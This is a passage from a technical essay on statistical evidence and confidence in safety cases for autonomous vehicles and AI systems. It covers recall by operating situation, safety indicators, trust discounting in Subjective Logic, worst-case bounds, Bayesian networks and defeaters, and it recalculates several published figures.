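A low overall rate can hide a dangerous condition that is rare in the data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose dividing a system's operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and estimating its performance in each one. They intend the method for data from the road, including from systems that run in a car without controlling it. Their demonstration uses a detector on a public set of labelled street images:

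| Situation | People found | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The 22 people in fog make up less than 0.1% of the total. Overall recall would still round to 65.3% if the detector had missed all of them.

Herd and colleagues treat fog as a situation that needs more testing before deployment. The evidence is already worrying, since the exact 95% interval for recall in fog runs from 8% to 45%, well below the figure for clear days. However, that interval assumes the 22 people are independent cases, and several of them may appear in the same image.

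Engineers calculate overall recall for a particular place by multiplying the recall in each situation by the share of encounters that happen in it, then adding the results. With the shares in this dataset, overall recall is again 65.3%. In a town where 10% of encounters happen in fog at dawn or dusk, it would be about 61%. Neither figure shows that the detector misses more than three-quarters of the people in fog.

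The method also handles uncertainty about which situation the car is in. If the estimated probability of rain is 80% and the car misses a pedestrian, the method adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. Confident mistakes about the weather distort the results more, especially for rare situations. Mislabelling 22 typical clear-day cases as fog, for example, would make recall in fog appear to rise from 23% to about 44%.

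Dividing the data among too many situations would leave most of them with almost no data. Ten conditions with three values each, for example, produce 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test set. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, even if the detector's performance has changed since. It can't account for a situation that nobody listed.

### Tying field data to a claim

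Companies collect far more data from vehicles than anyone can examine, and most of it has no stated connection to the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, makes that connection through safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold, and engineers attach it to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt and someone has to act. An ordinary performance measure, such as average journey time, is not attached to a claim in this way.

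Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as how often a detector reports low confidence, give earlier warning because the events they count are more common than crashes. However, someone has to show that these indicators predict crashes.

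In their example, a car must detect traffic cones around roadworks. Before release, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.7%. The indicator measures the share of nearby cones that the detector misses in each video frame, and a frame counts as a violation if this share is above a threshold. The choice of threshold matters. With ten cones in view and a threshold of 10%, a detector that still had its pre-release recall would violate the threshold in about 7% of frames if its misses were independent, so a single violation would be weak evidence that the detector had got worse.

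Herd, Heinemann and colleagues ran their example in a simulator, which stores the position of every cone. To find the cones a car has missed on a real road, its developer would need another sensor, a later detection of the same cone, or people to label recorded video, and each of these can be wrong. If fog hides a cone from both the camera and the sensor used to check the camera, the indicator will show no problem.

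Indicators can monitor the assumptions behind a test as well as the system's performance. In the earlier pedestrian example, a test set with too few night images made a failure rate of 3% look like 1%. Tracking the share of encounters at night would have revealed the problem within days, without requiring a crash.

Field data can also check the prediction of a whole test programme. Suppose tests before release predict one crash per million miles, and the cars have 12 crashes in their first 5 million miles. If the prediction were right, the chance of 12 or more crashes would be only about 0.5%, so something in the tests was probably wrong. A count close to the predicted five would be less informative, because the tests might have overestimated crashes at junctions and underestimated crashes with cyclists by the same amount. Comparing the predicted and actual counts for each type of crash makes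 such errors easier to detect.

### Rare failures and new versions

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 1.1 over that distance on average, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of having none. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one.

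A low crash rate also gives little warning of an unusual failure. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit and then dragged her. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road. Engineers could have looked for this failure by asking what the car does after a collision, but a record with no similar collisions would not have revealed it.

Updates create a different problem, because a safety record is direct evidence only about the versions that produced it. The IIHS data end in 2024 and exclude freeways. In the summer of 2026, Waymo announced preparations for driverless operation in four more cities, plans for driverless tests on freeways in Dallas, and tests of a new vehicle with a specialist on board. The earlier record supports claims about the new cities, freeway driving and the new vehicle only if someone can show that the differences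 don't matter.

It also takes a long time to detect whether an update has made crashes more frequent. At the rate in the IIHS study, 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, a developer needs about 32 million miles with the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled, using a one-sided 5% test. Waymo's reported total mileage grew by roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the whole fleet would need about two months to drive that far. For serious injuries, an earlier copy of Waymo's safety page gives a rate of about 0.01 crashes per million miles. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take around 900 million miles, and the developer would probably have released several more versions by then.

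A developer can limit any harm from an update by releasing it to a few cars first, but fewer cars take longer to accumulate the miles needed to evaluate it. The developer can learn more quickly by running the new software in a simulator that replays recorded drives. But if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind will not react. The simulator has to predict what that driver would have done, and the developer needs evidence that these predictions are correct.

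## Combining the two layers into one judgement

A reviewer may have a measured failure rate, an audit of the labels and an estimate of how well the test cases match real use. The reviewer must then combine these into a single verdict on whether they support the claimed safety target at the required confidence. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which can give different verdicts from the same numbers.

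### Opinions and trust discounting

Subjective Logic represents what someone knows about a statement as an opinion with three parts: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to one. After r successes and s failures, the opinion is

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W).

W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as results come in, and people usually set it to 2. Before any tests, u is 1. After eight passes and no failures, b is 0.8 and u is 0.2. A fourth number, the base rate, determines how to divide the uncertainty when someone needs a single probability. With the usual base rate of one half, that probability is b + u/2.

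With these settings, every opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution of the kind used earlier for test results, so writing a test result as an opinion doesn't change its interval. The formulas also convert opinions back into test counts. Since r + s + W = W/u, an opinion with an uncertainty of 0.01 carries the same weight as 198 tests.

The main reason to use opinions is that Subjective Logic has rules for combining them. Herd and Burton use trust discounting, which weakens one opinion according to the trust placed in its source. If the secondary evidence gives a belief t that the source is trustworthy, the discounted opinion is

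b′ = t × b, d′ = t × d, u′ = 1 − t + t × u.

Belief and disbelief shrink in the same proportion, and whatever they lose becomes uncertainty. Full trust (t = 1) changes nothing, while no trust (t = 0) leaves complete uncertainty, as if nobody had run the test. Distrust of the source never becomes disbelief in the claim, which makes sense because an unreliable test isn't evidence that the system fails. Several checks can be chained by multiplying their values of t.

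### The traffic signs recalculated

The network in Herd and Burton's experiment found 470 construction signs and missed 10, which gives an opinion with belief b = 0.975, disbelief d = 0.021 and uncertainty u = 0.004. Herd and Burton discount this opinion by a second one about the network's calibration, which they measure with the Brier score. For each sign, the score squares the difference between 1 and the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. The squares add up to 2.148 over the 480 signs.

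Some of the published numbers don't follow from the formulas. The paper gives a 95% interval for recall of 95.6% to 99.1%, but the Beta distribution for 470 and 10 gives 96.2% to 98.9%. The published range matches a 99% interval. The uncertainty about calibration should be 2/482, or 0.004, but the paper gives 0.0002. Dividing by all 12,629 test images instead of the 480 construction signs would produce that figure, so this may be the source of the error.

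| Opinion | b | d | u | Interval in the paper | Recalculated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 95.6% to 99.1% | 96.2% to 98.9% |
| Discounted, with calibration as printed | 0.970 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 94.0% to 99.4% | 95.0% to 99.1% |
| Discounted, with calibration corrected | 0.967 | 0.021 | 0.013 | – | 94.3% to 99.2% |

Fraunhofer IKS, the institute where Herd and Burton did the work, retells the example in *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*. It gives lower ends of 96% and about 95%, which match the recalculated intervals in the first two rows.

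Herd and Burton conclude that a cautious estimate of recall is at most 94%, not 98%. The corrected calculation gives nearly the same figure, but only because two errors roughly cancel. The 99% interval made the lower end too low, and the small uncertainty about calibration made it too high.

The paper then adds data coverage as a third link in the chain. As assumed coverage drops from 99.999% to 90%, the lower end of the range falls from 94% to 70%. This range also matches a 99% interval, and the lower end of a 95% interval would be about 78%.

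### Does calibration belong in the chain?

Correcting the arithmetic doesn't remove the earlier objection that a badly calibrated network can still have a correct recall count. Suppose two networks find the same 470 signs and miss the same 10. The first gives each sign it finds a probability of 99%, and the second gives 70%. Both give the missed signs 30%. The second network is badly calibrated, because it is right far more often than its probabilities suggest. The two counts are equally valid, but discounting puts the lower end of recall at 93% for the first network and about 78% for the second.

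The misses also count twice, because they lower recall and worsen the Brier score, which lowers trust in the recall. However, the published sum of 2.148 looks too small to include them. If the network chooses the most probable class, it must have given each missed sign a probability below one half, so each miss has a squared error above 0.25. Ten misses should therefore add more than 2.5 to the sum. Herd and Burton may have used a different version of the score.

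Discounting the primary result makes sense only if the secondary evidence helps show whether that result is right. An audit of the 480 labels or a check that the test bench ran the same software as the car would qualify. If the car might use a different confidence threshold from the test, engineers can measure recall at the car's threshold.

### Forty thousand tests that count as two hundred

A 2026 paper from the University of York applies the method to more suitable evidence. A system passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, auditors find that 997 of 1,000 labels are correct, and the test data are said to be 99.5% representative of real use. The paper reports an adjusted success rate of 98.76%, which is above the target of 98%, but the lower bound is below 98%, so the evidence is not enough to show that the system meets the target.

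The paper doesn't print all of its opinions. The figures from here on are recalculations from its counts and don't appear in the paper.

On its own, the test gives a success rate of 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 99.43% to 99.57%. The label audit gives a belief of 997/1,002, or 0.995. Multiplying this by 0.995 for representativeness gives t = 0.990. The discounted opinion has b = 0.985, d = 0.005 and u = 0.010. Its average is 99.0%, with a 95% interval from 97.2% to 99.9%. Plain discounting therefore also gives a lower bound below the target.

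An uncertainty of 0.010 carries the weight of about 200 tests. The calculation has in effect replaced 40,000 tests with 197 passes and one failure, and a test that small can't establish a 98% success rate. Running more tests would make no difference. Because u′ can never fall below 1 − t, the discounted evidence can never carry more weight than

W / (1 − t) − W

tests, which is about 199 here. Even if the system passed ten million tests without a single failure, the lower end would be 98.2%, so no test result could support a target of 99%.

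If auditors check n labels and find no errors, t = n/(n + 2) and the cap is exactly n. After an audit of 1,000 labels that finds no errors, any number of test results counts as at most 1,000. Supporting the earlier claim that a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, so auditors would have to check about 3,000 labels and find every one correct.

A small audit should reasonably limit what a large test can show, but discounting also treats known errors as if they were uncertainty. If auditors checked every label and found exactly 0.3% of them wrong, the error rate would be known exactly, yet discounting would still cap the evidence at about 665 tests.

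### A worst-case bound

A simpler approach is to ask how much damage the known problems could do. Let m be the measured failure rate, e the share of wrong labels and w the share of real use that the test data don't represent. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a failure, and the system fails on every unrepresented input. The true success rate is then at least

(1 − m − e) × (1 − w).

To allow for sampling, m and e should be the upper ends of their exact 95% intervals, which are 0.57% for failures and 0.87% for wrong labels. With w at the claimed 0.5%, the bound is

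(1 − 0.0057 − 0.0087) × (1 − 0.005) = 0.981.

So the success rate is at least 98.1%, and the claim passes. Each upper end has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that both are high enough is at least 95%. The calculation makes no assumption about whether the two samples are independent or where the wrong labels are.

This bound responds to better evidence more than discounting does. If auditors checked 10,000 labels and found 30 errors, the same error rate as before, the upper limit on the share of wrong labels would fall to 0.43% and the bound would rise to 98.5%. With discounting, the same audit would raise the cap only from about 200 tests to about 240.

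However, if the unrepresented share were 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the bound would drop just below 98% and the claim would fail. The verdict therefore depends on a representativeness figure with no stated uncertainty, and a reviewer should ask where that figure came from before accepting the result. The bound also assumes the worst about label errors. If the auditors recorded which way the labels were wrong, they could correct the failure rate instead, as with the scoring errors discussed earlier.

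### Different meanings of a one per cent doubt

The two methods give different results because the same doubt means something different in each. In the worst-case bound, a doubt of about 1% means the problems affect about 1% of cases, so the success rate can't fall by much more than one percentage point. Discounting allows success rates as low as 97.2% in this example, although the known problems could not bring the rate that low even at the upper ends of their intervals.

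A 1% doubt could also mean a 1% chance that the whole test is worthless, for example because someone tested the wrong version of the software. Suppose that in this case any success rate between 0 and 100% is equally plausible. The overall average is 99.0%, the same as with discounting. The two averages always agree because both equal t times the average from the test plus (1 − t) times one half.

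If there is a 1% chance that the test is worthless, there is a 99% chance that the true rate is very close to 99.5% and a 1% chance that it is almost anything. Discounting replaces this with a single Beta distribution around 99%, which has a very different spread.

| Meaning of the doubt | Lower end for the success rate (95% confidence) | Result against a 98% target |
|---|---|---|
| Trust discounting | 97.2% | Fails |
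| About 1% of cases are affected, with the worst outcome | 98.1% | Passes |
| A 1% chance that the whole test is worthless | 99.4% | Passes |

Discounting is the most cautious of the three methods at this level of confidence, but it greatly underestimates the chance of a much lower success rate. If there is a 1% chance that the test is worthless, there is about a 0.9% chance that the true success rate is below 90%. Under the discounted distribution, that chance is only about 1 in 50 million. For a system that could cause a serious accident, a reviewer should be more concerned about this error than about the strict verdict at 98%.

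The right method depends on the kind of problem. Label errors affect individual cases, so a bound or a correction suits them. Testing the wrong software version affects every case, and the best response is to check the version, because no calculation can correct for this error. Herd and Burton acknowledge that more empirical work is needed to find out how well discounted distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

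### Adding support

Discounting can only weaken evidence. In Subjective Logic, results can strengthen each other through fusion, which combines opinions about the same statement. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds: cumulative fusion for independent evidence, averaging fusion for dependent evidence, and weighted fusion to account for differences in confidence.

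Cumulative fusion amounts to adding the counts. If one test finds 470 signs and misses 10, and another finds 235 and misses 5, the fused opinion is the one for 705 found and 15 missed. The result is too confident if the two tests share evidence. Fusing the first test with a copy of itself would narrow its interval from 96.2–98.9% to 96.8–98.6%, although the copy adds no evidence. Averaging fusion would leave the interval unchanged.

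Shared evidence can be much harder to spot than a duplicated test. Suppose engineers split the 40,000 York tests into ten batches of 4,000, discount each batch by the same label audit and representativeness figure, and then fuse the ten results. Each batch keeps the weight of about 190 tests, so together they count as about 1,900. The lower end rises from 97.2% to 99.1%, and the claim passes. The test results are independent, but a mistake in the audit would affect all ten batches, so the engineers should fuse the batches first and then discount the combined result once.

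Herd and colleagues say that evidence often isn't independent in practice, for instance when several metrics come from the same dataset or model. They leave a systematic treatment of this to future work.

### Objections and runtime updates

New evidence sometimes contradicts a claim instead of just weakening its support. Subjective Logic can represent this with a challenge operator. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use a "refuting challenger", which moves belief in a claim to disbelief and leaves its uncertainty unchanged. Discounting would instead turn the lost belief into uncertainty.

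One application of the method is the traffic-cone detector described earlier, which found 2,334 of 2,440 cones before release. While the car drives, a monitor looks at ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. The method first combines the ten results with the existing opinion, so frames without violations slowly raise confidence, and then applies a penalty for any violations.

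The penalty can be severe. One violation in ten frames gives a belief of 1/12 that the indicator has failed. If the operator reduces belief in the claim by that share, it falls from 0.956 to 0.876. Adding the same ten results to the counts instead would change belief by less than 0.001. After the penalty, returning to 0.956 would take more than 400 clean windows of ten frames. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add some uncertainty to the starting opinion to allow for doubts about the data, which would speed up the recovery.

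The method is deliberately non-Bayesian. A violation calls for prompt action, while a window without violations is only weak evidence of safety. This is a sensible way to design an alarm, but it means the resulting number isn't an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

A more basic problem is that Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use the opinion from 2,334 hits and 106 misses as their confidence in the claim about the detector's performance. The resulting 0.956 is roughly the chance that the detector finds a cone, not the chance that the claim is true. These counts would make a claim of at least 90% recall almost certainly true and a claim of at least 99% almost certainly false, yet the confidence would be 0.956 for both. Judging the claim requires converting the opinion to its Beta distribution and comparing that with the required recall.

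Fusion also mixes counts of frames with counts of cones. With ten cones in view and independent misses, a detector whose recall had dropped to 80% would still pass about 97% of frames. Fusion alone would then slightly raise confidence in a detector that had become much worse, and only the penalty would lower that confidence.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents a set of uncertain statements and how they depend on each other. For each statement, someone specifies how probable it is given the statements that influence it. The laws of probability then determine how evidence about one statement changes the probabilities of the others. Unlike a chain of discounts, a network uses the scorer's reliability to interpret the test results and also uses the results to revise the estimate of that reliability.

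In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright modelled a safety argument with two lines of evidence, one from testing and one from verification. In one plausible example, adding the second line cut the remaining doubt to a third. In other cases, adding a second line reduced confidence in the claim, even though the new evidence entirely supported it.

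An invented example shows how good results can lower confidence. The target is at most one failure in 1,000 uses. Before testing, a reviewer considers three possibilities:

- The system fails once in 2,000 uses and the scorer works (90%).
- The system fails once in 100 uses and the scorer works (5%).
- A mistake in the specification makes the system miss its target and also prevents the scorer from recognising the failures (5%).

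Suppose the scorer then reports no failures. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system meets its target changes like this:

| Tests with no reported failure | Chance that the system meets its target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 3,000 | 80% |
| 6,000 | 47% |

The first 1,000 tests rule out the second possibility, so confidence rises. After that, a continued absence of failures starts to look too good. Even a system that meets the target would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure, whereas a scorer that cannot detect failures would never report one. The reviewer should plant a known failure to see whether the scorer detects it.

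Trust discounting can't produce this warning, because it fixes the trust in the scorer before the results arrive. But the network reveals the problem only because someone thought to include a mistake that affects both the system and the scorer. If the two were independent, clean results could never lower confidence in the system. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such effects occur when experts judge systems in practice.

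The probabilities in a network often come from experts, and precise numbers can make those experts seem to know more than they do. Herd and Burton describe an early method that asks people to rate their confidence on a five-point scale, from very low to very high, and converts each rating to a range of probabilities. They prefer Subjective Logic because it can use both measured results and qualitative judgements.

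Networks can also update while a system is in use. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build one for a self-parking car. They work back from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, to measurable conditions like fog, rain and lighting. As the car drives, it feeds its measurements of these conditions into the network, which returns a safety estimate and its variance.

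They also learn the limits of safe operation from simulation data, and people need to review such limits. For example, if the fog figures are visibility in metres, as in their table of conditions, one pair of rules allows fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is 2,615 metres or less but forbids it when visibility is better.

### From one result to a whole argument

A safety case contains many claims, and confidence in the top claim has to be derived from the evidence at the bottom. Herd and colleagues do this with a calculation they call conditional deduction, which attaches two opinions to each step, one for how far the conclusion holds if the premise is true and one for how far it holds if the premise is false. In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, they treat the safety contract the same way, as a deduction from its assumptions to its guarantees.

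When a claim needs all of its subclaims to be true, the method multiplies their opinions. When any one subclaim is enough, it uses the corresponding rule for "or". In the worked example from *Towards a compositional semantics*, every step keeps 95% of the belief if its premise is true. With three imperfect items of evidence, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

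Even with perfect evidence, the belief is only about 0.86 (0.95³), because the weakest path has three steps. With ten steps, it would be about 0.60. A team that splits one large step into several smaller ones to make them easier to review would therefore lower its score unless it also gave the smaller steps higher values.

Another approach is to count defeaters, the stated reasons why a claim might fail. If a team lists five and eliminates three, it writes its confidence as 3/5. Herd and Burton note that this doesn't mean 60%. The count gives every defeater equal weight, so the team could add 95 trivial ones, eliminate them all and reach 98/100 without addressing the two that remain.

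*Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence in safety cases, gives defeaters a degree of confidence too. It describes confidence with fuzzy sets, which allow a claim to belong partly to a category such as "high confidence". Users write their own rules for combining these values. Before calculating anything, the software checks that the rules meet 12 requirements for handling defeaters. This prevents some obvious mistakes, but rules that pass the check could still give a misleading answer.

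### Objections to numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, reviewed such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and a journal version followed in 2017. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when safety engineers used them. Proponents usually presented an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, without running controlled experiments or checking their methods against past cases.

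Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 proposals, according to Rushby (2017). They showed that the proposed techniques could give implausible answers and concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

The same kind of check works on newer methods. In the example from Herd and colleagues, the top claim requires two branches to hold, and one of them is that a particular hazard has been dealt with. If the evidence is perfect everywhere else but there is none for that hazard, the multiplication rule still gives the top claim a belief of about 0.30, with no disbelief. This is because the base rate gives the unexamined hazard even odds of being under control. Most decision-makers would reject a case with a score of 0.30, but a reviewer who looked at the diagram would reject it sooner and know what was missing.

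The York example raises a similar concern, because a developer who wanted a particular answer could choose the method that gave it. Three defensible readings of the same doubt gave lower ends of 97.2%, 98.1% and 99.4%, and splitting the tests into batches changed the verdict reached by discounting. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

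One reply is to apply probabilities only to arguments that reviewers have already judged to be sound, as the tool described in *CLARISSA Confidence Measures* does. By default, the tool adds up the doubts about each item of evidence to get the doubt about the top claim, so 20 items with 1% doubt each give 20%. This sum is a safe upper limit even if the doubts are related, provided that the claim follows when all the evidence is right. If the doubts were independent, the total would be about 18%, so the sum is only slightly too high in that case.

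This total helps assessors find the weak parts of an argument and compare arguments, but the tool doesn't use it to make the overall decision. Judging soundness first also deals with the missing hazard, because an argument with no evidence for a necessary claim would never reach the calculation.

A second reply is that engineers already accept weaker evidence for less dangerous systems and need some idea of what they are giving up. Rushby's example is DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels he lists. Without a measure of confidence, it is hard to say what the other 45 objectives achieve.

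Reviewers can also reach a judgement without an overall number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its authors have either dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide how much residual doubt is acceptable, and two reviewers may disagree without being able to say by how much.

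The objections have less force against a calculation like the worst-case bound, because its inputs are shares of cases that someone can measure and its result follows from them by simple arithmetic. The objections are stronger when the inputs are judgements that nobody can check, such as a 95% belief in a step of an argument.

Researchers could test the methods more thoroughly by simulating thousands of test programmes with known failure rates and known label errors, applying each method, and counting how often an inadequate system passes and an adequate one fails. That would settle questions about the arithmetic, but not about the judgements. Engineers would also have to want the results, and Herd and colleagues report that few practitioners currently use numerical confidence, mainly because it takes extra effort and there is little guidance on how to produce and interpret the figures.

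## Building a case that survives review

A safety case has to show which results support each claim and why those results should be trusted. In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly give a procedure for sorting this material into primary evidence, which supports the claim, and backing evidence, which gives reasons to trust the primary evidence. For every item, they ask whether that type of evidence can support that type of claim, whether the particular item can support it, and whether the people and tools that produced it worked properly.

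If the answer to any of these is no, the engineers need different primary evidence or a different argument. Backing evidence helps only when the answer is unclear. For example, auditing the labels on daytime images cannot make those images evidence about night driving.

Hawkins and Kelly answer the question about people and tools with a technique from HAZOP, a method that chemical engineers use to find hazards. Engineers apply a guideword to each part of the testing process. "Less", applied to the testers, could mean that they lack the necessary skill. "As well as" could mean that the developers are testing their own software. "Other than", applied to the test cases, could mean that someone defined the required output wrongly, so the tests pass although the function is missing.

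The results can go into a simple record. Take the pedestrian detector that has to find 99.9% of people, with 3,000 encounters and no recorded misses as the primary evidence. The findings below are invented:

| What the argument assumes | Doubt | Secondary evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector missed nobody in the test | Annotators overlooked some people, so nobody counted those misses | A second team labels 600 of the encounters from scratch | No overlooked people |
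| The test used the same network as the car | The car runs a compressed version | Engineers repeat the test on the car's own computer | Identical outputs |
| The test encounters resemble real ones | The test has too few encounters at dusk | Comparison with traffic records | Dusk makes up 2% of the test and 9% of real encounters |
| Finding a person at 50 metres leaves room to stop | Worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance | Track tests with worn brakes | The car stops within 38 metres |

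The row about dusk is clearly unresolved. The row about labels also needs more work, even though the audit found no overlooked people in 600 encounters. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of encounters could still include one, and the claim allows a failure rate of only 0.1%.

### A separate confidence argument, or none

Safety engineers disagree about where this second layer belongs. Hawkins and colleagues put it in the separate confidence argument described earlier. Wherever the confidence argument attaches to an assertion in the safety argument, the author has to justify believing the assertion, show that the remaining doubts have been identified, and explain why they are acceptable. A doubt is acceptable if evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or if the rest of the safety argument would hardly change without the assertion.

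In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) think a separate argument is unnecessary. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In their diagrams, every step of reasoning has a justification explaining why it is valid in its context. A reader with good reason to trust each step and premise already has good reason to trust the conclusion.

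They also want to keep safety cases short. If engineers use an established statistical method, the case should cite the method and explain why it suits the problem, without reproducing its theory. The case for a large system has one module for each component, which shows that the component delivers its guarantee when its assumptions hold. Other modules show that one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. If engineers replace a car's camera, they have to redo the camera's module and the modules that link it to other components, but the detector's module can stay as it is.

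McGeorge and Glomsrud seem to be right that, in principle, a sufficiently full justification could contain everything in a separate confidence argument. The format still matters in practice, because writers asked for a justification are encouraged to give reasons in favour, while a confidence argument has a compulsory place for doubts. A writer could offer "The test images are representative" as a justification without giving a reviewer any useful information.

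A separate argument is also a good place to record doubts that affect several lines of evidence. Suppose a track test and a simulation both use the same list of pedestrian types, and the list omits people in wheelchairs. Each test could be reasonably justified on its own, and nobody might notice that the omission weakens both. A separate argument does add length. Hawkins and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to cover every assertion in a large case, and they suggest starting with those that matter most to reducing risk.

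### Recording a doubt and its answer

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in argument templates for autonomous systems written for the UK's defence laboratory, distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a video of the detector missing a pedestrian. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as a suspicion that the annotators were careless. Secondary evidence can answer the suspicion about the annotators. After the video, the system or the claim has to change, unless someone can show that the video is misleading.

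Bloomfield and colleagues' templates start with a claim and the statistical confidence in it. Assessors then list doubts that the statistics don't account for, such as a wrong assumption, and restate the claim with the confidence that remains. Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to calculate this final confidence is a research topic. In many situations, assessors work on each doubt until they no longer consider it significant.

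Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw safety arguments, uses rectangles for claims and circles for evidence. Its dialectic extension adds objections to the drawing. An author writes the objection as a claim and links it to whatever it challenges. Someone can then challenge the objection in the same way.

For the detector, one doubt about the claim that the labels are correct might be that annotators overlooked people in dark clothing. The second team's results would be evidence against that doubt. If the reviewers find this answer convincing, they mark the doubt as defeated but leave it in the drawing, so that if the test set changes, the next reviewer can see that the answer depended on 600 encounters from the old one.

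In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues applied defeaters to a frontier AI safety case about cyber misuse. They found it hard to quantify confidence, although trying to do so could improve the case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, which matters because a team can always think of more.

### Where the checking can stop

Every check needs its own check, so people building a case need a reason to stop. The best reason is that the remaining doubt could not change the decision. Suppose a claim allows a failure rate of 1%, the test gives an upper bound of 0.4%, and nobody knows how the system handles a further 0.3% of real cases. Even if the system failed on all of them, the total would be about 0.7%, so nobody needs to investigate them before deciding. If the unknown share were 0.8%, the total could reach 1.2%, and someone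 would need to investigate those cases first.

Hawkins and colleagues also allow authors to stop when evidence against an assertion is merely unlikely, even if the argument depends heavily on that assertion. This is riskier, because the people who judge what is unlikely often want the case to succeed.

A developer can also decide when to stop checking without adding another layer of audits, by having two teams independently look for label errors in the same images and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's errors, so its 30 are probably about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 50. Together the teams found 46, so about 4 errors remain unfound.

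The estimated number of errors is too low if both teams overlook the same ones, perhaps because they follow the same unclear instructions. The developer therefore has to show that the teams had different instructions, tools and habits, which is usually easier than proving that either team was right.

Sometimes a chain of checks ends because someone with the authority to accept an assumption does so. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this in established safety engineering, where a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In British practice, the owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

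An accepted assumption can still be false, so the safety case should record who accepted it and what would reopen the question. For example, a record of the assumption "Dusk accounts for 9% of encounters" is more useful if it adds that engineers will review the case when the figure passes 12%.

### When the secondary evidence is poor

Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with at most 1% of harmful requests. A scoring program flags 9 of 3,000 answers as compliant, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.52% on the compliance rate. Reviewers then discover that the program detects only about 60% of compliant answers.

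The developer can easily repair the test here, because a better program can rescore the stored answers. If the requests themselves were faulty, the developer would have to run the model again, and the model might have changed by then.

The developer can also lower its estimate of the model's safety. Dividing the upper bound by 0.6, the estimated share of compliant answers that the program catches, raises the bound to 0.87%, which still meets the claim. But if the program catches only half of them, the bound is 1.05% and the claim fails. The developer therefore needs a cautious value for the catch rate, not just the best guess.

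Different evidence may help, such as having people read a random sample of the answers the program cleared. Hawkins and Kelly warn that additional evidence has to show something the existing evidence cannot. A second scoring program built from the same examples would probably miss the same answers as the first.

The developer can also narrow the claim, for example to English if the program works well in English and badly in other languages. Hawkins and Kelly point out that a change like this affects the claims that depend on it. A claim about English does not support the release of a model that people will use in 50 languages, so the developer would also have to restrict the service or find evidence for the other languages. Hawkins and colleagues also list limits on use, and design changes such as a backup, among the ways to deal with a gap in the evidence.

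If none of this works, the developer should withhold the claim. It can still report that the program flagged 9 of 3,000 answers and publish what the reviewers learned about the program. This is the hardest option to choose under commercial pressure, so it is sensible to decide before an audit which results would lead to withholding the claim.

### Experts, reviewers and confirmation bias

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats expert judgement as one of seven families of evidence. It can be primary evidence, as when specialists judge whether a model could carry out an attack, or secondary evidence, as when they judge whether a test was realistic. Hawkins and Kelly rate manual reviews as subjective and unrepeatable, and note that a review cannot directly demonstrate that software meets a requirement.

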